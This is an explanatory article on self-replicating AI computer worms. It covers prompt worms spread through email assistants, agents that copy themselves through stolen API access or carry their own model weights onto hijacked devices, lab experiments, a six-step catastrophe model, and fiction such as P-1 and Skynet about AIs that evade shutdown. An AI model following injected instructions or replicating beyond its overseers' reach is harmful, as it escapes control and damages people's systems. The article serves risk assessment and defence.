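# Self-replicating AI computer viruses and the prospect of a global digital catastrophe

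## What an AI virus is and what a digital catastrophe would require

A self-replicating AI computer virus is malicious software that uses artificial intelligence to copy itself from machine to machine. Researchers have built such programs inside sealed laboratory networks. Some of them worry that one could spread across the world and disable the computers that run electricity, water, payment or hospital systems for long enough to cause mass harm.

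### Basic terms

Strictly speaking, a *virus* is a program that copies itself by inserting its code into other programs. A *worm* is a self-contained program that copies itself from one computer to another over a network. In everyday speech, both are called viruses, but most of the programs that matter here are worms. Some worms need no action from the victim, while others depend on people to spread. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) points out that many early worms travelled by email and spread only when someone opened an attachment.

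A worm usually gets into a system through a *vulnerability*, a flaw that an attacker can use. An *exploit* is the code or method that uses the flaw, and a *patch* is the update that removes it. A *zero-day* is a flaw with no patch yet. An *n-day* is a published flaw, which stays dangerous on every machine that has not been patched. The *payload* is the part of the malware that does the attacker's intended work, such as encrypting files for ransom. Some attackers instead keep the hijacked machines running and control them together as a *botnet*.

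A *large language model* is a neural network that has been trained on text and can write, reason in words and produce program code. Training produces a long list of numbers, the model's parameters or *weights*, and a copy of the weights is for practical purposes a copy of the model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on servers they control and sell access to the models. An *open-weight* model is one whose developer publishes the weights, so anyone can download and run it without permission.

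Running a trained model to get output is called *inference*, and it needs memory and processing power on some machine. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, researchers at Anthropic linked 15 off-brand Android TV boxes, at about $55 each, to run one fairly small model. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, so a hundred-word paragraph would take nearly six minutes.

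An *agent* is a language model connected to tools and run in a loop, which lets a text generator operate a computer. Software describes the situation to the model, carries out the step the model writes, feeds back the result and repeats.

### Three things that people call an AI virus

People use "AI virus" for three different designs. Most importantly, they differ in where the model runs, which largely determines who can switch it off.

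A *prompt worm* is a text or image that gets an AI assistant to follow its instructions and pass it on to other assistants. Suppose an office worker's assistant reads and answers email. A message arrives with instructions hidden in its text, the assistant follows them and copies them into its replies, and the recipients' assistants do the same. The worm spreads without installing a program on anyone's computer. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on self-replicating prompts aimed at email assistants. A prompt worm can spread only through assistants that can send content, and the companies that run those assistants can filter their inputs and outputs.

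The next design is malware that queries a model hosted elsewhere. A worm lands on a laptop, sends a description of what it finds there to a commercial model through a stolen account, and acts on the answer. According to TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says*, Anthropic calls this an "API-based replicator" (an API is the interface through which other software uses a company's model). Anthropic describes it as a possibility, not something it has seen happen. The worm can stay small because it doesn't have to carry the model's weights. *Personality self replicators*, an Alignment Forum post about agents that copy themselves while relying on someone else's model, notes that weight files are very large and that some companies have begun to guard theirs against theft. The provider can close the stolen account, but that may not stop the agent, since a commenter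 on the post observed that it could switch models almost as easily as it changes its instructions.

A *weight-carrying worm* brings its AI model with it. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes a worm that takes its weights along as it reproduces, or downloads them again from a public site, and runs inference on the hardware it has hijacked. Such a worm could occupy the TV boxes in a block of flats and use their combined processing power to work out how to enter the smart oven next door. No provider can refuse it service, and there is no central machine to unplug. The worm that Guan and colleagues built at the University of Toronto is also of this type, though it kept its model on infected machines with powerful graphics processors.

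A virus that carries its own model is large. In Anthropic's simplified tests, GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model that completed the copying sequence without help from another model. Tom's Hardware reports that it has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte. A model that size does not fit on a television box, and the models that do fit could not finish the sequence. Even with a small model, the virus would have to send several gigabytes to each new victim, and TechRadar lists that transfer among the traces a defender could notice.

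Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described in his newsletter Import AI (2025) a prototype from the security company Dreadnode that uses an AI model already present on the victim's machine, so it neither carries weights nor calls a provider. Clark thinks language models are so large that any self-replicating program built on them would have to live as a parasite on its hosts.

The word "self-replicating" is also disputed. Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who has studied internet worms since the early 2000s, told Engadget for *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that Anthropic's framing is "somewhat of a misnomer", because the researchers split a model into pieces across several devices. The dispute is partly about wording, but splitting a model also affects how the worm spreads. If one model needs fifteen machines to run, the worm has to capture another fifteen before a second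 working copy exists.

### Six links between a worm and a catastrophe

For any of these programs to cause a global catastrophe, six things would have to happen:

1. The program copies itself without human help.
2. It adapts to unfamiliar targets.
3. It reaches a large share of the world's machines.
4. It reaches machines that run essential services.
5. The failure of those services brings down others.
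6. Recovery takes long enough to cause mass harm.

Self-copying sounds like a single ability and is in fact a sequence: find a machine, get in, move the files, start the copy, keep it running. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tests models on such component tasks separately, and it warns that success on every component does not guarantee success on the whole. Zhou and Freeman report the same gap from their own tests, in which models of 30 billion parameters and under managed many individual steps but made mistakes when stringing them together. Simple arithmetic shows why. A program that gets each of ten steps right nine times in ten, with no second attempts, completes the sequence only about 35 percent of the time. (Agents can retry, which helps them considerably.)

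AI would most change how a worm adapts. An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of exploits, and Guan and colleagues observe that patching those flaws has so far been enough to interrupt its spread. A worm that worked out a new approach for each target could look for another way in after a patch closed one. Bailey is less impressed by the novelty. He told Engadget that Mirai, a botnet its operators assembled from routers and cameras in 2016, already ran on many kinds of device, but that each new kind of chip required human work. He expects AI to take over that work and so change the economics between attackers and defenders, but he does not think Anthropic has demonstrated this "in a compelling way".

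ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026), an AFP report, says that Kimwolf, a botnet made up mostly of off-brand TV boxes, peaked at more than two million devices. That is large for a botnet but a tiny fraction of the billions of devices online. Some earlier worms spread further. According to Halstead and Righetti, individual hackers regularly released worms between 1998 and 2005 that infected anywhere from thousands to tens of millions of systems. Better security has since made that much harder.

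A worm could infect a hundred million machines without reaching any that control critical infrastructure. Turbines, pumps and railway signals run on specialised computers, which engineers call *operational technology*, and Halstead and Righetti judge that attacks on critical infrastructure require a much broader set of abilities than releasing a worm that destroys data. But malware can also disrupt essential services without infecting these specialised computers. A hospital can lose much of its service when its office computers fail, as parts of Britain's National Health Service did when the WannaCry worm spread in 2017. A botnet can also overwhelm a service with traffic without infecting it.

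Mirai did this to Dyn, a large American provider of the directory service that turns website names into network addresses. According to Engadget, the attackers were aiming at Sony's PlayStation Network. The attack on Dyn took Amazon, GitHub, PayPal, Reddit and Twitter offline for many users in the United States and parts of Europe. This was a *cascading failure*, which spreads because other systems depend on the part that failed. Engineers distinguish it from a *common-mode failure*, in which many systems fail at once because they share a component. A worm could cause either or both.

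How long recovery takes depends heavily on the payload. Some worms do harm only by clogging networks, as Melissa did in 1999. Halstead and Righetti expect recovery from these to be quicker and easier than from worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data. An operator can restart a congested network, but rebuilding thousands of wiped machines from backups takes far more work, and the backups may not have survived.

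The catastrophe requires every link to hold, so its probability is the chance that the program copies itself, times the chance that it adapts given that it copies itself, and so on down the list. If each of the six links had a 50 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones had held, the probability of the catastrophe would be about 1.6 percent. At 90 percent per link, it would be 53 percent. Nobody has measured these probabilities, and modest disagreements about each link lead to much larger ones about the total.

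Multiplying separate estimates for each link would also be a mistake, because the links are not independent. For example, adaptation and wide reach might both depend on how capable small models become. If strong and weak models are equally likely, and each link has a 90 percent chance of holding with strong models and a 10 percent chance with weak ones, then each link has a 50 percent chance overall. Multiplying those gives 25 percent, but the probability that both hold is 41 percent, because conditions that help the attacker at one link usually help at the other.

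Some dependencies favour the defender. A worm that carries its own model doesn't depend on any provider, but it is slow and conspicuous. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected machines to take days to double early in an outbreak. At three days per doubling, growing from one machine to two million would take about nine weeks, which is enough time to write and install many patches. They call even this kind of estimate rough. ETV Bharat also quotes Varun Chandrasekaran of the University of Illinois as cautioning that no one has independently verified Anthropic's work. A worm that runs on its victims' hardware also depends on their electricity and network connections, so one that brought down the grid early would cut short its own spread.

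### How bad is a catastrophe?

There is no agreed threshold for a digital catastrophe. Halstead and Righetti note that SB 53, a Californian law on advanced AI, sets its threshold at $1 billion of economic harm, while OpenAI tracks AI capabilities that could cause more than $100 billion. They estimate that WannaCry cost roughly $1 billion and NotPetya, another 2017 worm, roughly $10 billion, and that worst-case versions of the two could plausibly have cost on the order of $100 billion. By these estimates, NotPetya passed California's threshold and WannaCry may have, but neither reached OpenAI's.

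Money is the easiest measure to work with, which is largely why Halstead and Righetti use it and leave out effects on health. Another measure is the number of people without a service, but it means little without the duration. Ten million people without power for six hours and one million without it for sixty hours lose the same number of person-hours, but food spoils and backup generators run out of fuel in the longer outage. Most people have deaths in mind when they say "catastrophe", but deaths are hard to count because a death after an ambulance came late is usually recorded as a heart attack or a stroke.

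The severity of the attack on Dyn depends heavily on which of these measures is used. Judged by how many people noticed, it was among the most disruptive cyberattacks up to then, making several of the world's best-known websites unreachable on two continents. But service returned the same day, and Sony, the intended target, put its own loss at about $2.7 million in net revenue. The total loss across all affected businesses must have been higher. None of the four measures captures the geopolitical effects of Stuxnet, the worm that attacked Iranian nuclear centrifuges. Halstead and Righetti consider those effects possibly important and the worm's economic damage relatively limited.

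Laboratory experiments mainly provide evidence about self-copying and adaptation. Evidence about how many machines a program can reach comes from the history and mathematics of worms, and real attacks show how often malware gets to the computers behind essential services. Much of the best evidence about cascading failures and slow recovery comes from blackouts and software outages that did not involve malware.

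## Novels and films about viruses that become intelligent

Self-copying programs appeared in science fiction slightly before they appeared on any real network. Gregory Benford, a physicist who had worked on ARPANET (the research network from which the internet grew), published his short story "The Scarred Man" in May 1970. He later posted the text online in *The Scarred Man Returns*, along with a reviewer's verdict that it was the weakest story in his collection but remarkably accurate about computer viruses.

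In the story, two employees of a computer company write a program named VIRUS, which makes a computer dial telephone numbers at random. The program hangs up if a person answers, but if another computer of the same type answers, it sends over a copy of itself and both machines start dialling. Each copy uses a few seconds of computing time without permission and bills them to whichever customer is using the machine. The two employees then resign, set up as consultants and sell the cure, VACCINE. They continue to get business because infected machines keep reinfecting those they have cleaned.

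One of the two works out that VIRUS, at one call every twenty minutes, will reach half of the company's computers in North America in five months. The numbers hang together fairly well. If each infected machine makes 72 calls a day to ten million possible seven-digit numbers, five months is about right for a population of 8,000 computers, with infections doubling every eleven or twelve days early on. (Seven digits would only reach one area code, which Benford overlooks.)

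David Gerrold's novel *When HARLIE Was One* (1972) also has a VIRUS and a VACCINE. In a passage quoted in a 1992 post to the Cypherpunks mailing list, VIRUS erases itself from each computer as it moves to the next, so only one copy exists at a time. According to Mullins's *Antedating "virus" of the computer type* (2019), the Oxford English Dictionary takes its earliest example of "virus" in the computing sense from Gerrold. Mullins thinks Benford's story deserves at least a bracketed citation. 3OHA's *Malware in 1970s science fiction* (2022) counts at least five stories from that decade with viruses or worms much like the later real ones.

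Neither VIRUS can think. Programs that spread and become intelligent appeared in fiction later in the 1970s, and writers have returned to them regularly since.

### Brunner's tapeworms and the Xerox experiments

Self-copying network programs are called worms after the "tapeworms" in John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* (1975). The novel is set in early twenty-first-century America, where one data network carries nearly everything. Nick Haflinger, a fugitive from a secret government school for gifted children, can program the network from any touch-tone telephone. He and others write tapeworms, which, like the gut parasite, have a head and a long train of segments. One protects a confidential telephone listening service from government eavesdroppers because it would scramble the network's traffic if anyone attacked it. When an enemy sends another to cut off the utilities of a church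 where Haflinger is posing as the pastor, he releases his own to destroy the attacking worm.

The listening service's worm threatens to wreck the network, but Haflinger realizes that this would only deter a government that couldn't rebuild it, and he has seen signs of massive backups. So he writes a replacement that nobody can remove without dismantling the network. His last worm, which nobody stops, publishes the government's secrets to everyone and prepares to redirect money to people in need if a popular vote approves it. The government sends an aircraft to drop a nuclear bomb on the town that sheltered him, and he breaks into the military computers and forges an order that calls the plane back.

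The worm in John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* never becomes intelligent. It picks up code as it travels, until its creator, Nick Haflinger, no longer knows exactly what is in it, but it has no aims of its own. Brunner treats the outcome as a liberation. The novel is relevant partly because its worm takes over a country's finances without being intelligent.

A few years later John Shoch and Jon Hupp were working at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center on programs that spread across idle computers at night. A colleague pointed out the resemblance to Brunner's tapeworms. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) opens with a passage from the novel and describes Brunner's all-powerful version as "quite beyond our current capabilities".

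Their own worms used only idle computers. The centre had more than 100 of its Alto computers on one local network, and a worm consisted of several segments, each on a different machine. A segment went through the list of addresses in order, checking whether each computer was idle. If it was, the segment sent it a request to restart and load a copy of the worm. When one segment stopped responding, the others found a replacement. The programs contained no code for writing to a local disk, so users could trust them not to damage files. One worm displayed a cartoon of the day on screens around the building. Another was an alarm clock that telephoned people and kept working if any single machine failed.

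One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running, and in the morning they found that dozens of machines had crashed. Whenever a machine was restarted, the worm loaded its program onto it and crashed it again. Some of the computers were behind locked doors. The two suspected that a copy of the worm had been corrupted as it moved between machines, so that it could no longer start properly while the surviving segments kept searching for new hosts. They had built in an emergency stop, a message that made every worm on the network quit. It worked, but it left "100 dead machines scattered around the building".

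Shoch and Hupp meant no harm. They controlled the network and ran the worm only on machines where they had permission. They found that a worm could multiply by accident. If someone unplugged the middle of the network cable, each half of a two-part worm lost contact with the other and started a replacement, so reconnecting the cable left two worms. Shoch and Hupp added a monitoring program that could shrink or kill a worm that grew too large, a safeguard an attacker would have no reason to include. After the test period their worms ran without trouble, one of them for over a month.

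Programmers had the idea before Brunner supplied the name. Shoch and Hupp trace it to the ARPANET of the early 1970s, where a program named Creeper moved from computer to computer. A later version sometimes copied itself, and a companion program, Reaper, tracked down the copies. Novels probably did more to spread the idea beyond specialists. Scientific American credits *The Shockwave Rider* and *The Adolescence of P-1*, a novel published two years later, with helping to promote the idea of a replicating program.

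### Minds that grow in the network

In Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), a program becomes intelligent as a result of spreading between computers. Gregory Burgess, a student at the University of Waterloo in Canada, reads how a set of matchboxes can learn to play noughts and crosses, and writes a program that learns to break into IBM mainframes in a similar way. It follows telecommunications links to other computers, records which attempts failed, and passes everything it has learned to each new copy. After the university expels him, Burgess rents time on commercial computers and gets the program to work. He then sends a second program to kill it, and assumes this has succeeded when the first program stops responding.

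Three years later P-1 contacts Burgess at his job. It now occupies 20,000 mainframes, almost every computer in the United States, and converses in fluent English. Burgess had designed it to look for more resources and avoid detection, and P-1 explains that its mind developed from these drives because they were close enough to hunger and fear. It kills a naval investigator by falsifying an air traffic display. It also wants to run on a secure military computer that could keep working through power cuts. Burgess arranges this, and soldiers attack the building. Burgess dies, P-1 sets off explosives that destroy everything inside, and the program seems to be gone until the last page, when it types a message on a terminal in Waterloo.

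*BYTE* magazine complained in 1981 that 1970s mainframes could not have supported such an intelligence, and suggested that Ryan should have set the book in the 1990s. By the novel's figures, P-1 has a total of 5,800 megabytes of memory, or about 0.3 megabytes per computer. The total is enough to store a small current open-weight model, but GLM-5.2, the large model from Anthropic's tests, takes up more than 170 times as much. Speed would have been an even bigger problem than memory, because P-1's computers were connected by telephone lines.

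In *Maelstrom* (2001), a novel by Peter Watts, who trained as a marine biologist, people have tired of rewriting viruses and the filters against them, so they build genes and random variation into both and let them evolve by natural selection. The internet fills with digital predators and parasites whose generations last a fraction of a second. It becomes so hostile that people rename it Maelstrom, but they keep using it because they have no alternative.

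In the human plot, Lenie Clarke comes ashore from a wrecked deep-sea station carrying a microbe that could outcompete all other life. Rumours about her are so popular that messages containing her name get copied and passed along, so any program that carries her name has an advantage. In *Maelstrom* the network's wildlife eventually assembles into a colonial superorganism that manipulates events in her favour, which helps the microbe spread. No one programmed the superorganism to do this. It is never eliminated, and its descendants are still loose in the sequels.

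A second failure in the story is closer to present worries about AI. The authorities rely on "smart gels", computers grown from nerve cells. In the excerpt published by Barnes & Noble, an executive recalls that engineers taught the gels to protect data from the wildlife. The gels overgeneralised and came to prefer simple systems to complex ones, so they favoured the microbe over the existing biosphere when they had to weigh the two.

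In a review of the novel, Schellenberg (2002) saw an affinity between Watts and Brunner. Both wrote about a society that can't switch off its network. Virus-like ants had already invaded the net in Rudy Rucker's *The Hacker and the Ants* (1994), where a programmer takes the blame, but the invasion serves mostly to advance a conspiracy plot.

Unusually for a novelist, Watts has revisited his own forecast. In *Going Viral* (Watts, 2012) he put the release of evolving malware "maybe a decade or so away", but also gave a good reason to doubt it. People who write malware want it to do a particular job, such as stealing card numbers or breaking centrifuges, while a program that evolves will drift towards whatever helps it reproduce. Only someone who wanted indiscriminate destruction would release it. In *Some People Just Want to Watch the Internet Burn* (Watts, 2024), with the decade over, he was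 "a bit surprised" and even disappointed that it hadn't happened. It would take theory and simulation to judge whether evolution could make malware intelligent if someone did try.

### Minds built as weapons

In the recent films, engineers instead build a machine for one purpose and it outgrows that purpose. In *Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* (2003), directed by Jonathan Mostow, a computer virus spreads through the civilian internet and then into military networks. The American general in charge of Skynet, an AI meant to run the country's defences, is reluctant to connect it. As military systems fail, his superiors press him to let Skynet destroy the virus. He gives in, but Skynet is the virus. The heroes set out to blow up its central computer but find only a fallout shelter, because Skynet is running on millions of ordinary machines in offices and student rooms. It starts a nuclear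 war that nobody can prevent. The film barely explains how Skynet became self-aware.

*Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) and *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025), both directed by Christopher McQuarrie, have an AI called the Entity as their villain. It starts as an American cyberweapon planted aboard a Russian submarine to sabotage it. The Entity tricks the crew into sinking their own vessel, escapes, and enters banks, intelligence agencies and defence networks. It can falsify anything that appears on a screen, so officials go back to typewriters and paper. In the second film it takes control of the world's nuclear arsenals, one country after another. The agent Ethan Hunt retrieves its original source code from the submarine's wreck and combines it with a colleague's malware. The Entity retreats into a single storage device, which a pickpocket pulls out at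 the right moment.

The plots of both films depend on whether the AI has an original copy that can be attacked. In *The Final Reckoning* it does, at the bottom of the sea, while the heroes of *Terminator 3* go after one that doesn't exist. *Terminator 3* is more realistic on this point, because many computers hold copies of an open-weight model's parameters, and destroying the developer's copy would not affect the others.

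The route a writer chooses also decides how much warning people get and who could cause the disaster. Evolution in the network takes many generations, which gives defenders time to notice, but it needs nobody who understands intelligence. A designed mind can appear suddenly, and in these films only a superpower can build one. (*P-1* is a mixture, since Burgess designs the learning and the two drives but never plans the mind.)

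Researchers who built AI worms in laboratories took a shortcut that none of these writers used. A company trains and publishes a general-purpose language model, and someone else attaches it to a program that copies itself, so the intelligence exists before the worm does. This is closer to Skynet than to Watts's wildlife, but far more people could do it, and the model doesn't need to rebel because the person who releases the worm can tell it what to do. Unlike P-1, which becomes a person by accumulating mainframes, a worm with fixed parameters doesn't get cleverer merely by spreading, although two million copies of a small language model have far more computing time than one.

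### What the plots leave out

The table compares the five stories with the six links between a worm and a catastrophe, counting the two *Mission: Impossible* films as one.

| Link | *The Shockwave Rider* | *The Adolescence of P-1* | *Maelstrom* | *Terminator 3* | *Mission: Impossible* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies itself | Described | Described step by step | Happened before the story | Happens off screen | Happens off screen |
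| Adapts to new targets | Absorbs code, with little explanation | Learns from failed break-ins | Evolves | Asserted | Assumed |
| Reaches many machines | The national network | 20,000 mainframes | The whole internet | Millions of computers | Networks worldwide |
| Reaches essential services | Utilities, finance, government | Telephone exchanges, air traffic control | The network everyone relies on | Military command | Banks, nuclear arsenals |
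| Brings down other services | Threatened | Absent | Part of the setting | Nuclear war instead | Feared |
| Slow recovery | Depends on backups | Absent | People live with the damage | Nuclear war instead | Averted |

Ryan gives the fullest account of how a program copies itself and adapts. A reader could list the stages by which P-1 gets into a computer, whereas Skynet and the Entity are already nearly everywhere when the characters learn about them. Films have less time to show these stages, and a program working through a list of addresses is dull to watch.

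The last two links get the least attention. Nuclear weapons appear in three of the five stories, and in both films they replace a cascade of failures. Once a program controls the missiles, the writer doesn't need to explain how a failed payment system leads to a medicine shortage, or why engineers can't restart a power station. But most people who worry about worms and infrastructure have that slower kind of disaster in mind.

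Brunner comes closest to treating recovery as a problem, since Haflinger's strategy depends on whether the government has good backups. The *Cyberpunk* games show more of the aftermath, though they spend little time on how many people died in the first month. In their history, a hacker named Rache Bartmoss leaves behind programs that wreck the worldwide network after his death in 2022. More than twenty years later, people still rely on small separate networks, and the authorities have put up a barrier, the Blackwall, to keep out the rogue AIs that remain in the old network.

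### Stories as evidence

A story can show that a sequence of events is coherent. Benford had to work out how VIRUS would find its next computer, who would pay for the computing time and why a cleaned machine would be infected again, and his answers still make sense. Stories can also point to a possibility that specialists have neglected. Shoch and Hupp write that they included their emergency stop because of "an ill-formed but very real concern" that a worm might get out of control. Their colleague had mentioned Brunner's novel during the first experiments, and it plausibly contributed to the precaution, though they don't say so.

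Fiction can't show how likely any of this is. Each added detail makes a plot more convincing but less probable, because one more thing has to be true. Watts supplied a biological mechanism, a motive and a rough date, and the date passed without the events he described. Novelists also write about worms that cause disasters, not ones that infect a few thousand machines and stop spreading, so fiction makes disasters seem more common than they are.

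Stories also need a villain, which makes self-awareness seem necessary for a program to be dangerous. Skynet and the Entity become self-aware before they are a threat, and P-1 has to be able to hold a conversation. The Xerox worm disabled about a hundred computers, probably because of a corrupted file. A worm that uses a language model to choose its next target needs to be good at breaking into computers, but it can encrypt a hospital's records without being aware of anything.

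Some of the details have held up well. Benford's characters compare VIRUS to wind-up toys that wind each other up, but agree that the toys would run down, while VIRUS keeps going because it uses "somebody else's energy". Jack Clark made nearly the same point when he said that a self-replicating language model would have to live as a parasite. P-1's mind runs across many hijacked computers, none of which could hold it alone, and Anthropic's researchers did something similar on a very small scale with their television boxes. Like Skynet in *Terminator 3*, the weight-carrying worm that Zhou and Freeman describe has no central machine.

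The stories were much less accurate about program size. Ryan at least has P-1 look for more memory, but Skynet and the Entity spread without the trouble a large language model would have fitting onto the next computer.

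## Theory and simulation of programs that reproduce and evolve

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out, without using a computer, how a machine could build a complete copy of itself. He died before finishing his book on the subject, *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, and Arthur Burks completed it in 1966.

### A description used twice

Self-reproduction seems to lead to an endless regress. If a machine copies itself from a blueprint, the copy also needs the blueprint in order to reproduce. The blueprint therefore apparently has to include a drawing of itself, which includes a smaller drawing of itself, and so on.

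Von Neumann solved this problem by using a single description for two purposes, first as instructions to follow and then as data to copy. His machine has a constructor, A, which builds whatever a description specifies; a copier, B, which duplicates a description without interpreting it; and a controller, C, which runs the other two in the right order. The description of a machine X is written φ(X), and the whole machine is given its own description, φ(A+B+C). The controller starts the constructor, which builds a new A+B+C. It then starts the copier, which makes a second φ(A+B+C), and attaches this to the new machine, which is now a complete copy of the original. The description never has to describe itself, because the copier duplicates it directly.

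Living cells do much the same with DNA, which they use as instructions for making proteins and also copy for their descendants. The scheme also allows evolution. If the description covers an extra part, E, then an error in the section about E produces a machine with a different E, and the copier passes the error on to all later generations. An error in the section about A, B or C will usually produce a machine that can't reproduce.

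Von Neumann set his machine in a grid of cells, each in one of 29 states. A program on an ordinary computer can replicate much more easily, because the hardware already exists and the program's file serves as its description. It only has to copy the file and get another computer to run it. Jean-Yves Marion traces the theory of such programs to two results from the 1930s. Alan Turing showed that one machine can run any program supplied to it as data, and Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem implies that a programmer can always write a program that uses its own complete text.

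### Why no program can detect every virus

Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, defined a virus as a program that can alter other programs so that they contain a copy of it, which may differ from the original. Harm is not part of the definition, and Cohen's examples include a virus that asks the user's permission and then compresses other programs to save disk space. The definition excludes the Xerox worm, which did not insert itself into other programs.

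Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, had already proved that no program can tell viruses from all other programs without error. The proof uses self-reference:

1. Suppose someone has written a perfect detector, D. Given any program, D always finishes and correctly answers "virus" or "not a virus".
2. Write a program, CV (for "contradictory virus"), that runs D on CV's own code.
3. If D answers "virus", CV infects nothing. It is therefore not a virus, and D was wrong.
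4. If D answers "not a virus", CV infects another program. It is therefore a virus, and D was wrong again.

D gives the wrong answer about CV either way, so a perfect detector can't exist. The argument doesn't depend on how D works, so it also applies to a detector built from a language model. Cohen used a similar construction to show that no program can always decide whether two versions of an evolving virus are equivalent.

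This result shows only that every detector makes at least one mistake, which could be as rare as one in a thousand years. Cohen points out that any particular virus can be caught by some detector, though some virus can also get past any particular detector. A detector can, however, avoid missing viruses by accepting false alarms. In the extreme case, it would label every program a virus and be useless, but allowing a computer to run only programs on an approved list is a practical version of the same idea. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, argues that the theory is a reason to redefine the problem and look for methods that work well in practice.

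Attackers run into similar limits. Cohen discusses a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine code) designed by Ken Thompson, which could recognise the login program and add a secret way in. It could also recognise new versions of itself and add the same trick to them. As a defence, Cohen suggested writing a login program and compiler so unlike the originals that the "best AI program of the day" could not recognise them in time. This would probably have worked in 1984, but it would be a weaker defence now because language models are much better at working out what a piece of code is for.

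For catastrophic risk, Cohen's analysis of how viruses spread probably matters more than the proof. He imagined a virus that does nothing noticeable until a set date, when it sends every infected machine into an endless loop. He thought that if it had reached the world's computers, it would stop most computer use for a significant time. It could spread that far if people share information, recipients can pass it on, and computers can treat what they receive as a program. He saw no fundamental difference between data and programs, because whether something is a program depends on how the recipient interprets it. Prompt worms exploit this, since an AI assistant may take the text of an email as instructions. The only policy Cohen considered provably safe was isolation, which few organisations would accept.

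Cohen was not worried about a virus arising by chance, which he compared to monkeys at keyboards. Evolution is a more serious possibility because selection keeps successful variants. He expected that evolving viruses and defences would shift the balance between the two, but thought the outcome was unclear in all but the simplest cases.

### Tierra

Thomas Ray, a tropical biologist, tested what self-copying programs do when they can evolve. According to *TIERRA*, a Stanford web page about his work, an MIT hacker introduced him to Core War, a game in which small programs compete for control of a simulated computer's memory.

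Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, wrote that viruses and worms could replicate but "fortunately" could not evolve. He called ordinary machine code "brittle", because almost any random change to a working program breaks it. He therefore designed a simulated computer, Tierra, whose language was meant to let programs survive mutation. The language had only 32 instructions, and a jump found its destination by searching for a matching pattern, so jumps could still work after code moved. Ray also used the simulation for containment. He worried that programs evolving in real machine code might escape and be hard to eradicate because they kept changing, whereas Tierra's programs were only data to the real computer.

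Ray wrote a single ancestor by hand, a program of 80 instructions that only copied itself. He let its descendants fill a memory of 60,000 instructions. The system gave each program short turns on the processor. When the memory was 80 percent full, the system began deleting programs, generally starting with the oldest and those that made the most errors. The system also flipped a random bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so roughly one copy of the ancestor in every 12 to 30 contained a copying error. Ray set no goal for the programs, and those that left more copies became more common.

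Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions, which took Ray's laptop well under an hour. One of them arose from a single flipped bit. The ancestor used short patterns to mark the parts of its code, and the mutation turned the marker for its copying routine into the marker for the end of the program. The mutant measured itself as 45 instructions long and produced offspring of that length, which lacked a copying routine. Programs in Tierra could run their neighbours' code but not overwrite it, so the offspring reproduced by using the copying routine of any full-length program nearby. When parasites became too common, they could no longer find enough hosts and their numbers fell.

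In the arms race that followed, some programs with 79 instructions resisted the parasites, and a 51-instruction parasite later overcame the resistance. Other programs evolved to capture the parasites' processor time and use it to copy themselves, which drove the parasites extinct. Their descendants included 61-instruction programs that could reproduce only beside others like themselves, and 27-instruction programs that exploited this cooperation. All this happened within about a billion executed instructions.

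The 27-instruction cheats depended on their neighbours, but the smallest self-sufficient program in Ray's later runs had only 22 instructions. It took 146 processor steps to copy itself, compared with 839 for the ancestor's first copy. Other runs stopped shrinking at 27 or 30 instructions, apparently because no small change led to anything better. In one run of 15 billion instructions, a surviving program had evolved what programmers call "unrolling the loop". It copied three instructions on each pass instead of one, which saved time on bookkeeping.

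Ray wrote none of these tricks into the ancestor, and he admitted that his own program was not particularly clever by comparison. But all the tricks are ways to copy faster or to exploit other programs that copy, because Tierra selected for nothing else.

### Avida and the value of intermediate steps

Avida, a later system, gives programs extra processor time for doing logical operations on numbers. In a 2003 experiment, Richard Lenski, Christoph Adami and colleagues tested whether these programs could evolve the hardest operation on their list, which compares two numbers bit by bit to find where they match. It evolved in 23 of 50 populations when simpler operations also earned extra processor time, but in none of 50 when only the hardest operation did.

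This is good evidence that mutation and selection can produce a complex ability without anyone writing the code for it. It is also evidence that such an ability evolves only if each step towards it is rewarded. Lenski and colleagues chose which operations to reward and by how much. The internet has no such reward scheme, although some abilities may happen to benefit a self-copying program.

### Attempts to evolve malware

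Adami later took up malware. In *Darwin Inside the Machines*, Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami (2011) argue that computer viruses could evolve as organisms do. Their argument is theoretical, and they did not build such a virus. They point out that existing viruses could already change their appearance with every copy, but every copy behaved the same way. Selection can improve behaviour only if copies differ in how they behave.

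Brittle code is the main obstacle to the evolution of computer programs. Evolution reportedly works best when between 10 and 40 percent of mutations are harmless, because a lineage can then accumulate changes until a useful one appears. The machine code of ordinary PCs tolerates changes in only a fraction of a percent of a program. If half a percent of mutations are harmless, the chance of surviving three in a row is one in eight million, compared with one in 125 if 20 percent are harmless.

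Iliopoulos and colleagues suggest that a virus could get round this by taking in whole pieces of working code, since such additions are more likely to leave it running, but they do not measure how much more likely. Their best real examples are accidents, such as an error in Microsoft Word that produced thousands of corrupted variants of macro viruses (viruses written in the scripting language built into documents). A variant could still spread if the one command that copied it was intact. So scripts tolerate damage better than machine code does, but this does not show that they can gain complex new abilities.

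They also answer the objection that evolution is slow. Bacteria in a laboratory took about 31,500 generations to evolve the ability to feed on citrate. They expect computer viruses to go through that many generations within weeks. That requires a new generation about every minute, which might be possible for a very small program with plenty of targets. They concede that evolution might mostly lead to harmless forms, as it often does in biology.

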